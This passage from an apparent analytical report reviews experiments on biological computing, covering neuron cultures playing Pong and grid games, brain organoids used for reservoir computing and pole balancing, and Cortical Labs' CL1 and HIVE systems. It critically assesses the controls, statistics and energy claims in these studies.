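The cultures did lead at 70 rallies, but this doesn't show that cells learn better than software in general. Khajehnejad and colleagues did not test newer reinforcement-learning methods designed to need fewer attempts. They did test a program based on active inference, a method derived from the free energy principle, and it learned faster than the standard programs. If changing the algorithm on the same computer narrows the gap, at least part of the gap comes from the algorithm.

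The study gives better evidence that the cells were reorganising. Activity at different electrodes was more strongly correlated in the last two minutes of play than in the first two, and separate groups of electrodes became more connected. Neither change appeared while the cultures rested. However, correlated activity does not show which synapses had changed.

### Four thousand hours on a small grid

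DishBrain used one set of pulses that its designers chose after a few pilot studies. Zhou and colleagues, from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, searched for better pulses. Their cultures controlled an agent that could step forward, turn left or turn right to reach food on a 6-by-6 grid. A simulated smell had one value for food to the left, another for food straight ahead, and a third for food to the right or behind.

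Each value became a pulse rate. With a range of 4 to 40 pulses a second, for example, left was 4, ahead was 22 and right was 40. In the final layout, electrodes in the middle of the chip all delivered the same pulses, and three outer regions at equal distances from them stood for the three actions. The region whose spike count rose most above its usual level decided the move. Because the layout did not favour the correct region, the cells had to respond to different pulse rates by firing more in different regions.

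The search varied six properties of the encoding: the lowest and highest pulse rates, the strength and width of the pulses, and two timing settings. Each of the two rates had four options and each of the other properties had three, giving 1,296 combinations. The team tested these on 16 cultures in runs of 30 moves, then tested a shortlist of 64 on ten other cultures. Five of these cultures made 150 moves without a break, and the other five made 150 moves in five episodes of 30, with two-minute rests between episodes. The search took about 4,000 hours of play across all 26 cultures and ended with 12 preferred settings.

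With the best settings, the cultures scored 1.18 times as much as a DQN in the run without rests and 1.25 times as much in the run with rests. They scored 3.6 and 5.6 times as much, respectively, as a replay of spontaneous activity from cultures that were not learning. To see whether the cultures had learned the right responses, Zhou and colleagues calculated how often the action matched the smell. A player choosing at random would be right a third of the time.

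| Share of correct responses | Episode 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of settings | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Top 10% of settings | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Bottom 1% of settings | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Top 1%, shuffled decoder | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Nutrient fluid, no cells | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The rise from 0.39 to 0.53 comes almost entirely from the last episode and is based on few decisions. The exact fractions in the paper are consistent with 392 decisions per episode, with 154 correct in the first and 207 in the fifth, when the cultures were still wrong nearly half the time.

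The control without cells shows that the electronics could not solve the task by leaking signals from one side of the chip to the other. But it scored well below the third expected from random choices, so its score does not reliably indicate how an untrained culture would perform.

In the shuffled-decoder control, the researchers took the recordings from the top settings and swapped which region stood for which action. Performance fell to about chance, which they interpret as evidence that the cells had learned the specific layout. But the average would have fallen even if the high score were pure luck. There are six ways to assign three actions to three regions, and each decision is correct under exactly two of them. The six scores therefore always average one third, so if the true assignment scores 0.53, the other five must average 0.29.

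In one shuffle, the researchers swapped left and right but kept forward the same, and the score still rose, from 0.33 to 0.41. The cultures had therefore mostly learned when to step forward. The reward rule may explain this. The smell's strength depends on distance from the food, which a turn does not change, so a culture apparently received the same random pulses whether it turned toward the food or away from it.

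### Luck, selection and the rival network

The top 1 per cent were chosen after the scores were known, so their high scores may be partly due to chance, as may the low scores at the bottom. But selection explains a high average more easily than a steady rise, and the rise also appears in the top 10 per cent, at about half the strength.

The best way to guard against lucky results is to retest the settings on cells that weren't used to choose them. Zhou and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they moved their shortlist from the first sixteen cultures to ten new ones, grown from a different mix of cells. They report that the settings also produced learning in different cultures during different sessions. This makes it unlikely that the whole effect is a quirk of one dish, though they say they don't know how far it carries over.

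The victory over DQN is harder to interpret. To give the program a fair chance within the rules, the team tried about 9,500 versions of its settings. But DQN's network had only 8 hidden units and learned from each move only once. A standard DQN stores its past moves and learns from them repeatedly, which is one of the main ways it makes up for having little data.

The cultures may not have started each trial fresh. Each went through many trials separated by two-minute rests, the same gap as between episodes within a trial. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out effects carrying over from one trial to the next. The network they were compared with had no such earlier experience.

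DQN levelled off at about 0.75 of the maximum score when the team allowed it up to 1,000 episodes instead of the original five. It needed at least four times as many episodes as the cultures to match what they had achieved after five. The cultures had not levelled off by then, so how well they could eventually perform is unknown.

A fourfold saving in data is interesting for such a crude arrangement, but the culture took far longer than a computer would. With the best settings, each move lasted two to four seconds and the feedback twice as long, so 150 moves took 15 to 30 minutes. A computer can run 600 moves of such a small network in about a second. A culture would need 50 to 100 hours for 1,000 episodes of 30 moves.

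The task is also simple enough that a programmer would not normally use a neural network for it. Three smells and three actions make only nine combinations, and a program could keep a running score for each in a small table. Zhou and colleagues deliberately excluded such methods because they wanted to compare the culture with a system that learned more like a biological network. That is a sensible choice for studying how cells learn, but a designer choosing hardware would want to know how the culture compares with the best program available, which this experiment did not test.

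### Sixty electrodes and 200,000 cells

Finding a way to deliver one of three messages took four thousand hours because the interface between the cells and the computer is crude. Zhou and colleagues' chips had 60 electrodes for about 200,000 neurons, or one for every 3,300 cells, so an electrode could not pick out a single neuron. DishBrain's chip could record in much finer detail, but it had only 8 electrodes for stimulating about a million cells.

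As a result, cultures receive very little information. A signal for one of three smells conveys at most 1.6 bits, and each move with its feedback took at least six seconds, so the culture received less than 0.3 bits a second about its situation. In DishBrain's pilot studies, rallies grew longer as the team added detail to the signal about the ball, which suggests that too little information limits how well cultures perform. Better electrodes and ways of encoding signals might therefore reveal abilities that present experiments miss.

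Most of the complexity of the neurons in a dish does nothing for the task unless someone finds a way to direct it. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which an artificial network needed five to eight hidden layers to imitate a detailed computer model of a single neuron from a rat's cortex. A dish of 200,000 neurons is in this sense far more complex than the competing network with 8 hidden units, yet it learned only a little more from the same number of moves.

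More electrodes would help with signals but would not let engineers program the cells. If each neuron in the dish had only 1,000 synapses, a fifth of Bostrom's figure for the brain, the culture would have 200 million connection strengths, and nobody can set them directly. An experimenter can only send pulses and rely on the cells' own learning rules to strengthen the right connections. Those rules evolved inside animals, where reward chemicals help guide learning.

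Neurons settle and connect differently in each dish, so a setting that works on average may still fail in a particular culture. DishBrain had to adjust for differences in activity between its motor regions, and cultures with very lopsided activity never beat the controls. Zhou and colleagues changed their layout after the first stage because neurons covered the chip unevenly.

The 2022 paper suggested that a general intelligence made from living neurons might in theory arrive before an artificial one. By 2026 the cultures were learning when to step forward on a grid of 36 squares, while GPT-6 Astra was mastering unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people. Cultures could still improve quickly from such a low base, especially if researchers optimise the decoding and feedback as well as the encoding, which Zhou and colleagues propose as the next step.

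A company also could not copy a well-trained culture as it copies a trained model, because nobody can read out all the synapses in a dish. Each new culture would have to learn from scratch, including any that replaced a culture whose cells had died.

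## Experiments on brain organoids

The cultures that played Pong did not keep their improvement from one session to the next. Kagan and colleagues suspected that the cultures lacked the right cell types for long-term memory, and perhaps the right structure. Brain organoids have more cell types and more structure, but a ball of tissue is harder to keep alive than a single layer of cells.

### What a third dimension adds

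A neuron in an organoid has neighbours on every side, as in a brain, whereas one in a flat culture can connect only with cells beside it. The cells in an organoid also partly organise themselves as they grow. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues started with clumps of 3,000 mouse stem cells. Within a month the clumps contained neurons typical of the upper and deeper layers of the cortex, inhibitory neurons (which quieten other neurons) and astrocytes, a kind of glia.

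Human organoids can be even more varied. In *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems*, Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues (2025) grew organoids containing neurons that use at least five different chemical messengers, including dopamine, as well as cells that wrap axons in fatty sheaths.

An organoid has no working blood supply, sense organs or body, and its cortical layers are incomplete. Experiments have so far made little use of its depth. Robbins and colleagues, for example, used a flat chip that recorded only from the side of the organoid resting on it.

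### Tissue as a reservoir

In the Pong experiment, the score could improve only if the cells changed. Reservoir computing is a way to get useful work from a network that nobody knows how to train. An input disturbs the network, called the reservoir, and a small program learns to read the resulting activity. In symbols,

r(t+1) = F(r(t), u(t)) and y(t) = W r(t).

Here u is the input, r the activity of the reservoir and y the answer. F is whatever the reservoir does to its inputs, and need not be known. Training adjusts only W, the weights of the readout, which is the program that reads the activity. The method works if different inputs have different effects on the reservoir, and if those effects last long enough to change its response to later inputs.

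Cai, Ao and colleagues (2023) used a human brain organoid as the reservoir in a system they named Brainoware. Its best-known test used 240 recordings of eight Japanese men saying vowels. After two days of training, Brainoware recognised the speaker about 78 per cent of the time.

ScienceAlert's *Scientists built a functional computer with human brain tissue* describes the task as picking out one man's voice, while Popular Science's *A 'brain organoid' biochip displayed serious voice recognition and math skills* describes it as telling all eight men apart. The second description fits the score better. If each man made the same number of recordings, always answering no would be right 87.5 per cent of the time in the first task, while guessing at random among the eight men would be right only 12.5 per cent of the time in the second.

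The 78 per cent score is for the whole system, including the readout, which learned from the correct answers. Alam El Din and colleagues describe Brainoware's organoid as showing a form of unsupervised learning, meaning that it adapted to repeated signals without feedback about which answers were right. To measure how much of an improvement comes from the tissue, an experimenter can use a drug that stops synapses from changing and train the readout as before. Any improvement that remains must come from the readout.

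Brainoware also learned to predict the Hénon map, a sequence of numbers that looks erratic but follows a simple rule. In its usual form the rule is

x(n+1) = 1 − 1.4x(n)² + 0.3x(n−1).

To predict the next number, a system has to square the current one and remember the one before it. After four days of training, Brainoware did this better than an artificial network without a long short-term memory unit, and slightly worse than networks that had one. The result suggests that the organoid's responses were complex enough for the task and that it retained some information about recent inputs. But a computer programmed with the rule can do the same job with a few multiplications.

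### Braille with and without the organoid

Another way to find out what the tissue contributes is to remove it and see whether the readout does worse. *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* (Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier, 2025) reports this comparison. A robot arm slid a touch sensor across raised Braille letters, 50 times for each of the 26. Software divided each recording into eight regions and described each region with four numbers, which set the strength, length, number and timing of the pulses at one of eight electrodes. The electrodes stimulated a human organoid about half a millimetre across, and a standard classification program tried to identify the letter from the number of spikes at each electrode.

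| What the classifier received | Numbers per letter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes from one organoid | 8 | 61% on average |
| Spikes from three organoids | 24 | 83% |
| The pulse settings, with no organoid | 32 | 82% |

Random guessing would score about 4 per cent, so the organoids passed on some information about the letters. But a single organoid lost much of the information in the pulses, and three together did about as well as using no organoid. Three might have done better than one because of useful differences between them, as Liu and colleagues suggest, or simply because more measurements were taken. The researchers could check by giving one organoid the same letter three times and combining its responses.

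The researchers also corrupted half the channels with four kinds of error. The three-organoid system then scored between 68 and 83 per cent, compared with 55 to 67 per cent for the classifier that read the pulse settings. They conclude that the organoids made the system more robust. However, they added the errors to the spike counts after the tissue had responded, so the organoids never received a faulty signal. The advantage may come from having three versions of much the same message, which a computer could get by storing extra copies.

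Liu and colleagues say their study examines how to get signals into and out of organoids and does not test learning.

### Balancing a pole

Robbins and colleagues did test learning, in a study later published in Cell Reports in 2026. Their mouse organoids had to balance a pole hinged to a simulated cart by pushing the cart left or right. The task is difficult because small errors grow quickly.

The researchers first recorded each organoid's spontaneous activity to locate individual neurons. Then they stimulated each neuron 50 times to see which others fired in response. They used the responses to choose two neurons to receive signals about the pole's angle and two whose spikes would move the cart. They set aside another 5 to 12 neurons for training.

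An attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees. If the last five attempts had been shorter on average than the last twenty, the organoid received a training signal, a burst of pulses lasting about a third of a second. In one condition, the burst went to five training neurons at random. In another, a reinforcement-learning program chose a pair of neurons, favouring pairs whose stimulation had previously led to improvement. A third condition had no training signal.

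The organoids usually played for 15 minutes and then rested for 45. A 15-minute cycle counted as proficient if its better attempts lasted at least 20.5 seconds, a threshold that the best random controller reached only 1 per cent of the time.

| Training signal | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random neurons | 68 | 4.4% |
| Pairs chosen by the program, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
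| Pairs chosen by the program in every cycle | 141 | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), reports success rates of 46 per cent with chosen signals and 4.5 per cent with random ones. That tenfold difference comes from two kinds of experiment. A fairer comparison uses only the experiments that alternated between conditions, in which chosen signals did about five times as well as random ones. The random and no-signal conditions each produced only three proficient cycles, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The cycles also came from just 16 organoids, whose performance rose and fell over several hours, so neighbouring cycles were not independent.

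The controls matter because, as Robbins and colleagues note, other researchers found that even a hydrogel (a lifeless, water-rich gel) improved at Pong when they connected it to the game. If passing current through the material were enough to explain the result, random signals should have worked about as well as chosen ones.

The computer program did part of the learning, since it had to discover which training signals helped. But it sent no training signals during an attempt, and never sent them to the neurons that received the angle or moved the cart, so the balancing itself depended on the tissue. It also depended heavily on which neurons the researchers chose. The strength of the direct connections found before training accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the experiments' best scores. When no attempt in the first cycle lasted 10 seconds, the researchers tried other neurons.

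The improvement disappeared after 45 minutes of rest. David Haussler, one of the researchers, suggests that longer-lasting learning will probably require organoids that include several of the brain regions involved in animal learning.

The experiment is important mainly as evidence that cortical tissue can adapt to a task without a body or the brain's usual reward circuits. Control engineers can balance a pole like this with a formula containing four adjustable numbers, so the task doesn't need an organoid.

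### The machinery of memory

If organoids forget within an hour, they may lack a component that lasting memory needs. Alam El Din and colleagues looked for such components in human organoids up to 14 weeks old. They found synapses, receptors for glutamate and GABA (the brain's main excitatory and inhibitory messengers), and immediate early genes, which neurons switch on soon after strong activity and which help make brief changes at synapses last.

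Tests with drugs showed that several of these parts were working. A drug that makes neurons more active increased the output of two of the genes. Another, which blocks NMDA receptors (a type of glutamate receptor that many forms of learning require), completely stopped the organoids' coordinated bursts of spikes.

The team then tried to change the synapses directly with theta-burst stimulation, short groups of pulses that researchers often use to strengthen synapses in brain tissue. They aimed 32 electrodes at a single neuron in each well and repeated the treatment four times at 13-minute intervals. They report that connections both strengthened and weakened, and that some of these changes were brief while others lasted longer.

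The organoids had no task to learn, so these are signs that the components of memory exist, but they don't show that an organoid can remember anything useful. Growing the organoids for longer might not produce the missing components, because the activity of genes for synaptic signalling fell between 8 and about 12 weeks, while markers of astrocytes increased.

### Responses that fade with use

A biological computer would have to respond to signals for months without wearing out. In *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026) found a possible obstacle. They placed three human organoids on chips with 4,096 electrodes and gave two of them ten strong pulses, 30 seconds apart, on each of five days. The third organoid, a control of the same age, received its first pulses on day 7.

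| Share of electrodes that detected a response | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First organoid | 94% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 9.5% |
| Second organoid | 42% | 72% | 14% | 100% | 12% |
| Control | – | – | – | – | 93% |

The control makes ageing an unlikely explanation for the collapse. The other two organoids could still respond on day 7, since the first pulse produced a large burst in both, but their responses faded during the session. Averaged over all ten pulses, the response on day 7 was smaller than on day 1 by about three quarters in the first organoid and about 30 per cent in the second. Nadimi and colleagues suggest that synapses may run short of the chemicals they release, and that neurons may gradually become less sensitive after repeated strong stimulation.

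The result needs repeating because there was only one control. The second organoid's figures are also erratic. Its response had already dropped to 14 per cent on day 3, then recovered fully the next day. The pulses were much stronger than those in the Braille study, at a nominal 100 microamps compared with 4 to 20. Gentler stimulation might do less harm, and Robbins and colleagues ran one of their experiments for more than 48 hours.

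Electrodes far from the stimulation detected the response at practically the same time as those nearby, so the organoid reacted with a single burst across the whole network. Reservoir computing is useful only if different inputs produce different patterns of activity. Each organoid received only one pattern of pulses, so the experiment could not show whether a different pattern would have produced a distinguishable burst.

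### Why organoids stay small

Without blood vessels, oxygen has to diffuse in from the surface, and the cells use it up on the way. For a ball of tissue that consumes oxygen evenly, the largest radius at which some still reaches the centre is

R = √(6DC/M).

D measures how quickly oxygen diffuses, about 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres a second in tissue. C is the oxygen concentration in the surrounding fluid, about 0.2 moles per cubic metre if the fluid is in contact with air. M is the rate at which the tissue uses oxygen, roughly 0.026 moles per cubic metre each second for a human brain that uses 17 watts in 1.4 litres. These values give a radius of about 0.3 millimetres, so an organoid as active as a brain could be at most about 0.6 millimetres across.

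A large organoid would have a living shell about 0.18 millimetres thick around a dead core that too little oxygen reaches. The shell would make up about a quarter of an organoid 4 millimetres across, but less than 1 per cent of one the size of a human brain. In real organoids the shell can be somewhat thicker, because immature cells use less oxygen. The depth oxygen reaches grows only with the square root of its concentration, so pure oxygen, which is about five times as concentrated as the oxygen in air, would only slightly more than double the depth.

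Laboratories can avoid dead cores by slicing organoids, growing them attached to a surface or improving the flow of nutrient fluid around them. These methods keep small organoids healthy but don't make thick blocks of tissue possible. A brain avoids dead cores because capillaries run close to nearly every neuron.

Researchers have grown organoids together with cells that form blood vessels, which can assemble into tubes. The tubes also have to join into a network, connect to a pump and carry fluid to every part of the tissue. UMC Utrecht, a Dutch university hospital, lists the blood supply and the layering of the cortex among the features that are still incomplete. Grafting an organoid into an animal lets the animal's vessels grow into it, but the organoid then depends on a living host.

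### Growing up at human speed

Most organoids live for months and resemble the brain before birth, but they can mature further if researchers keep them alive longer. *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026), an announcement from the US National Institutes of Health, describes human organoids that a Harvard team kept alive for nearly six years. Their cells developed features normally seen after birth, at about the same pace as in a child, and the neurons kept firing for at least two years.

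The cells seem to control the timing of their own development. When the team moved cells from old organoids into young ones, the transplanted cells continued from the stage they had reached and skipped steps that the young cells around them still had to go through. This suggests that engineers might find a way to speed up development. Until they do, a company that wanted mature human tissue would have to wait years for each batch. Mouse tissue develops much faster, which is one reason Robbins and colleagues used it.

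Organoids also vary between batches, and even those with the same mix of cells can be wired differently. The Harvard team had earlier found a way to make the mix of cells consistent, and *Human cortical organoids recapitulate inter-individual variability in infant brain-growth trajectories* (2025) reports similar cell types and shapes in organoids from different stem-cell lines of the same person. But Robbins and colleagues found that the detailed connections varied greatly between their organoids, so they had to map each one before it could play. A manufacturer would probably have to map every unit too.

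### From a peppercorn to a cortex

Harvard University describes the long-lived organoids as the size of a peppercorn, with more than a million cortical cells each. UC Santa Cruz says that even smaller organoids can contain up to several million neurons. The human cortex has 16 billion neurons, some 16,000 times as many as an organoid with a million. It has at least 1,600 times as many as the 10-million-cell organoids that Smirnova and colleagues hope to build. A superintelligence would presumably need more neurons than a human cortex, or a much better way of using the same number.

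As with neurons in a dish, adding more cells to an organoid would not by itself give it a brain's architecture. An embryo provides chemical signals that vary by place and time, and later the eyes, ears and body send signals that refine the wiring. Stouffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal uncoupling of radial glia lineage progression in cortical organoids*, found that organoids lack outside cues that the cortex's parent cells need to produce the right variety of cells at the right times. A larger organoid would still lack those cues, so growing one could just produce more tissue with the same faults.

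Engineers could instead connect many small organoids, which would be easier to keep supplied with oxygen. They would need about 16,000 organoids with a million neurons each to match the number of neurons in the cortex. The chips that Robbins and colleagues used can stimulate through at most 32 electrodes at a time, so 16,000 chips would provide about half a million input channels, or one for every 31,000 neurons. Engineers would also have to decide which organoids to connect and what signals to send between them.

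## Biological computers in operation

Customers can already buy or rent small biological computers, though nobody has linked thousands of organoids. Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind DishBrain, makes one called the CL1. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out organoids over the internet through a service called Neuroplatform.

### What the customer gets

A CL1 is about the size of a shoebox. Inside, human neurons grow in a flat layer on a chip with about 60 electrodes, and a life-support system controls their temperature and gases and filters out waste. A built-in computer sends pulses to the neurons, records their spikes and runs the simulated world they act in. TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026) gives the price as $35,000, or $20,000 each in a rack of 30, and reports that the first 115 units began shipping in 2025. Customers can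 also use one remotely for $300 a week, according to TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells*.

Cortical Labs advertises that the neurons live for "up to 6 months", but they need care during that time. Zhou and colleagues changed the nutrient fluid by hand every day for 17 of the 26 cultures in their grid experiments, and used the built-in pump for the other nine. They also let the cells mature on the chip for 60 days before testing them. If the six months begin when the cells go onto the chip, those 60 days are a third of the advertised maximum lifespan.

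FinalSpark's organoids are half a millimetre wide and contain about 10,000 neurons each. Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons* described the company's service for researchers soon after its launch in 2024, when access to the organoids cost $500 a month. Each processing unit held four organoids with eight electrodes apiece, and FinalSpark could stimulate the cells electrically and reward them with dopamine. The organoids lived for about 100 days on average. Researchers at nine institutions had access, and one team was trying to find which electrical and chemical signals change an organoid's activity. FinalSpark's stated goal is to run AI on 100,000 times less energy than it takes to train leading models.

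### 200,000 neurons or 800,000

Reports differ on how many neurons a CL1 contains. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives a figure of 16 million neurons for a rack of 20 CL1s, or 800,000 each, while Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives about 200,000 each for the same rack.

The larger number is most likely a capacity, and the smaller one is what researchers have actually used. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* says that 200,000 neurons played the game, but a unit "can house about 800,000". Zhou and colleagues put 200,000 neurons on each chip in their mixed cultures, half cortical and half from the hippocampus. Their cortical cultures left out the hippocampal half, so they apparently started with only 100,000. These are all starting counts, and some cells will have died by the time an experiment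 begins.

### Racks in Melbourne and Singapore

Cortical Labs unveiled a facility in Melbourne in March 2026. According to IBS Electronics' *Cortical Labs Brings Biological Computing to Melbourne and Singapore Data Centers* (2026), it has 120 units. A rack of 20 units followed in August at the National University of Singapore, whose medical school grows the cells. The data-centre company DayOne provided the money and the infrastructure.

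In its announcement, NUS Medicine (2026) calls the rack a way to expand AI capacity "with significantly lower power intensity". Stan (2026) pointed out in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* that the announcement gives no energy figures. Cortical Labs told reporters that a unit uses about 25 watts and a full rack 800 to 1,000 watts. Twenty units would need about 500 watts, plus whatever the rack's shared equipment uses. That is very little for a server rack, but the rack's efficiency can't be judged until someone measures how much work it does. NUS Medicine also credits the savings to "brain-like organoids", although the CL1 cultures that Zhou and colleagues describe are flat.

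DayOne says the partners will first measure performance and efficiency, then move the system into a commercial data centre. They are considering up to 1,000 units, if the technology works and regulators approve. Even at 800,000 neurons each, 1,000 units would have less than 1 per cent as many neurons as a human brain.

### Fifteen units working together

In October 2026 Cortical Labs presented HIVE, a system that connects 15 CL1s. Edwards (2026), in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers*, reports the company's results on a task in which a virtual character finds its way across a grid:

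| Player | Share of the maximum score |
|---|---|
| DQN, the learning program used in the earlier grid experiment | about 32% |
| Best single CL1 | 40% |
| Several CL1s choosing moves together | about 70% |
| CL1s divided into specialist groups | about 80% |

In another test, connecting seven units raised accuracy at recognising symbols from about 80 per cent to 99 per cent. These are large improvements, but the cultures might not have had to exchange any information to produce them. Suppose seven units are each right 80 per cent of the time, make their mistakes independently and vote. The chance that at least four are right is

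Σ C(7,k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(7−k), for k = 4 to 7,

which is about 97 per cent. If there are more than two symbols, wrong votes can be split among several of them, so the right answer can sometimes win with only two or three votes. Voting alone could therefore explain most or all of the gain. To find out, the researchers could record from seven unconnected units and let a program count their votes.

The comparison with DQN has a similar problem. Combining several programs often improves their results too, so it would be fairer to compare the 15 cultures with 15 DQNs arranged in the same way. The earlier DQN also reached about 75 per cent of the maximum on its grid when it had many more attempts.

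Cortical Labs says the cultures began to specialise without being taught. However, Edwards attributes the highest score to a setup where the researchers divided the work among the cultures. HIVE's clearest benefit may be reliability, since each culture's performance varies from day to day and the others can continue if one stops responding.

### What learned to play Doom

In February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a shooting game from 1993. One of the company's scientists acknowledges in the video that the neurons played "a lot like a beginner" and that their character often died in the game.

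The system came out of a hackathon that Cortical Labs held with Stanford University. Cole explains how it works in *doom-neuron*, the project's published code and notes. An artificial neural network called the encoder receives the screen image and the distances to nearby walls, then sets which electrodes pulse, how strongly and how often. The neurons respond with spikes, and a decoder converts the spike counts into actions such as walking, turning and shooting. When the player does well or badly, the cells receive feedback pulses, and a standard reinforcement-learning program (Proximal Policy Optimization, which also played Pong against DishBrain) adjusts the encoder and decoder.

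In the Pong experiment only the cells could improve, but in Doom the encoder, the cells and the decoder can all learn at once. The encoder has the full picture of the game, and could learn to send whatever pulses make the cells produce a useful action. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* compares the cells to a bad game controller with eight buttons, which the program presses to make the cells press one of seven others.

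Cole argues that the cells did learn, and offers two pieces of evidence. One is that learning stopped completely when he replaced their spikes with random numbers or with zeros. This shows that the decoder wasn't ignoring the cells and playing by itself. But the same thing would happen if the cells had learned nothing and only passed on the encoder's instructions. The test with zeros is especially weak, because the decoder in the video multiplied each spike count by a weight and added nothing else, so with no spikes its output was the same whatever happened in the game.

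Buntz (2026) then ran Cole's program entirely in software for a trade magazine article, *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, and found a similar pattern without any neurons. In the main set of 451 runs, the player passed a modest threshold 27 per cent of the time with the normal signal, 7 per cent with noise and 8 per cent with silence. Results varied a lot with the random starting point, and the player never killed an enemy. Buntz concluded that the decoder needs a meaningful signal, but that only a test with live cells could show whether they learn. Because the gap between the normal signal and noise appeared without cells, such a gap is not enough to show that cells are learning.

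Cole's other evidence is more promising. He reports that the score kept improving after he froze the encoder, so something else must have been learning. It could have been the cells, but he gives no numbers and does not say whether he also froze the decoder, which can learn under the program's default settings.

A better test would freeze both the encoder and the decoder and compare two groups of cultures. One group would receive feedback about its own play, and the other would receive a recording of that feedback, unrelated to its own actions. If only the first group improved, the cells must have learned from the consequences of their actions. Repeating the test without cells would check for faults in the electronics.

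That would still leave open whether the cells made the system better. One way to test this would be to have the same reinforcement-learning program control the seven actions directly, with the same amount of practice. Scientific American reports that the hybrid did better than the algorithm "running on its own", but gives no figures. The comparison may refer to Cole's tests with noise and zeros, in which the program had to act through a broken channel. Cognitive Wonderland suspects that the program would play better without the cells.

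### Energy per neuron

Zhou and colleagues measured the CL1's power consumption, taking 96,186 readings from 67 units over two days. The median was 22.7 watts, and all but 2 per cent of the readings were between 10.6 and 25.5 watts.

A CL1 therefore uses slightly more power than a human brain but supports only a tiny fraction as many neurons. It has 200,000 neurons and uses 0.11 milliwatts per neuron. A human brain runs 86 billion neurons on 20 watts, which is about 0.23 billionths of a watt per neuron, or 490,000 times less.

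| | 200,000 neurons per unit | 800,000 neurons per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Power per neuron | 0.11 milliwatts | 0.028 milliwatts |
| Multiple of the brain's figure | 490,000 | 120,000 |
| Units needed for 86 billion neurons | 430,000 | 107,500 |
| Total power | 9.8 megawatts | 2.4 megawatts |
| Price at $35,000 a unit | $15 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Price at $20,000 a unit | $8.6 billion | $2.2 billion |
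| New cultures needed each day | about 2,400 | about 590 |

The last row assumes every culture lasts the full six months. Supplying that many cells would also be difficult. Cortical Labs says it could produce hundreds of millions of neurons without major changes to its process but would need different technology for billions, according to Neowin's *This is an actual "living" computer, sort of*.

Even then, the buyer would not have a brain, because neurons in different boxes cannot form synapses with one another. They would have to communicate through about 60 electrodes per box and the electronics connecting the boxes.

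The cells use almost none of the machine's power, so these figures don't show that neurons are inefficient. At the brain's average rate, 200,000 neurons would need about 47 millionths of a watt, or two millionths of what the machine draws. Life support and electronics use the rest. This may explain why Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* says the CL1 reportedly uses less energy than a calculator, which could be true of the cells but not of the whole computer.

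If H is the power used by the supporting equipment, n the number of neurons and c the power each neuron uses itself, then

power per neuron = c + H/n.

In a CL1, H/n is enormous because n is so small. If the same 22.7 watts of equipment could support 86 billion neurons, the whole machine would use about 43 watts, roughly twice as much as a brain. In practice, H would grow too. Pumps and heaters can serve more tissue without a proportional increase in power, but a larger culture also needs more electrodes to get information in and out, and each channel adds electronics. A thick piece of tissue would also need something like blood vessels. An engineer would mainly need to find out how quickly H grows, which cannot be measured using machines that each hold one small culture.

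Saving electricity is also a poor reason to buy a CL1 at today's prices. The machine costs $35,000, and running it for six months uses about 100 kilowatt-hours, or roughly $20 at household rates.

### What a fair benchmark would count

Zhou and colleagues reject comparisons based on FLOP/s per watt because FLOP/s is a poor measure of what neurons do. They note that a workstation with a GPU uses about 600 watts. But comparing that with the CL1's 22.7 watts is no better, because it ignores how much work each machine does.

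The grid experiment allows a comparison of the energy that a culture and the DQN program need to reach the same score. A culture's 15 to 30 minutes of play would use 20,000 to 41,000 joules at 22.7 watts. The DQN program needed at least four times as many moves to do as well, but that is only about a second of computing, or 600 joules on a 600-watt workstation. The workstation could run for more than half a minute before it used as much energy as the fastest culture, so it probably uses much less energy despite needing more practice. A cheap, low-power computer would use even less.

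This is only a rough calculation for one very simple task. A proper benchmark would measure all the electricity each system uses, including any outside computer that encodes signals, decodes spikes or learns. In the Doom demonstration, for example, much of the computation ran on a separate machine. The benchmark should also include the energy used to make the hardware, to grow and replace the cells (including cultures that fail), and to search for good settings for both systems.

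Researchers should compare a biological computer with the best program for the task, running on suitable hardware, and report time, money and number of attempts as well as energy use. They could also report the tissue's energy use separately to help estimate what a larger machine might achieve, but a customer has to pay for the whole system.

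## Experiments that add neurons to living brains

A CL1 uses almost all its electricity to keep a small culture alive and connect it to a computer. An animal's body keeps neurons alive without equipment, so some researchers put laboratory-grown brain cells into living brains. Most of these researchers want to study or treat disease, but their experiments also show whether extra cells can make a brain more capable.

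Most importantly, a living host provides blood, which lets tissue grow larger than an organoid can in a dish. The review *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair* describes human organoids that researchers put into damaged areas of adult rats' brains. Three months later, the organoids had grown and contained many of the rats' blood vessels. The host also provides senses, a body to act with, and a brain that exchanges signals with the new cells. Another review, *Using Brain Organoids to Explore Human Neurobiology*, reports that neurons in grafted organoids develop more branches and synapses than those in organoids of the same age in a dish, and send axons throughout the host's brain.

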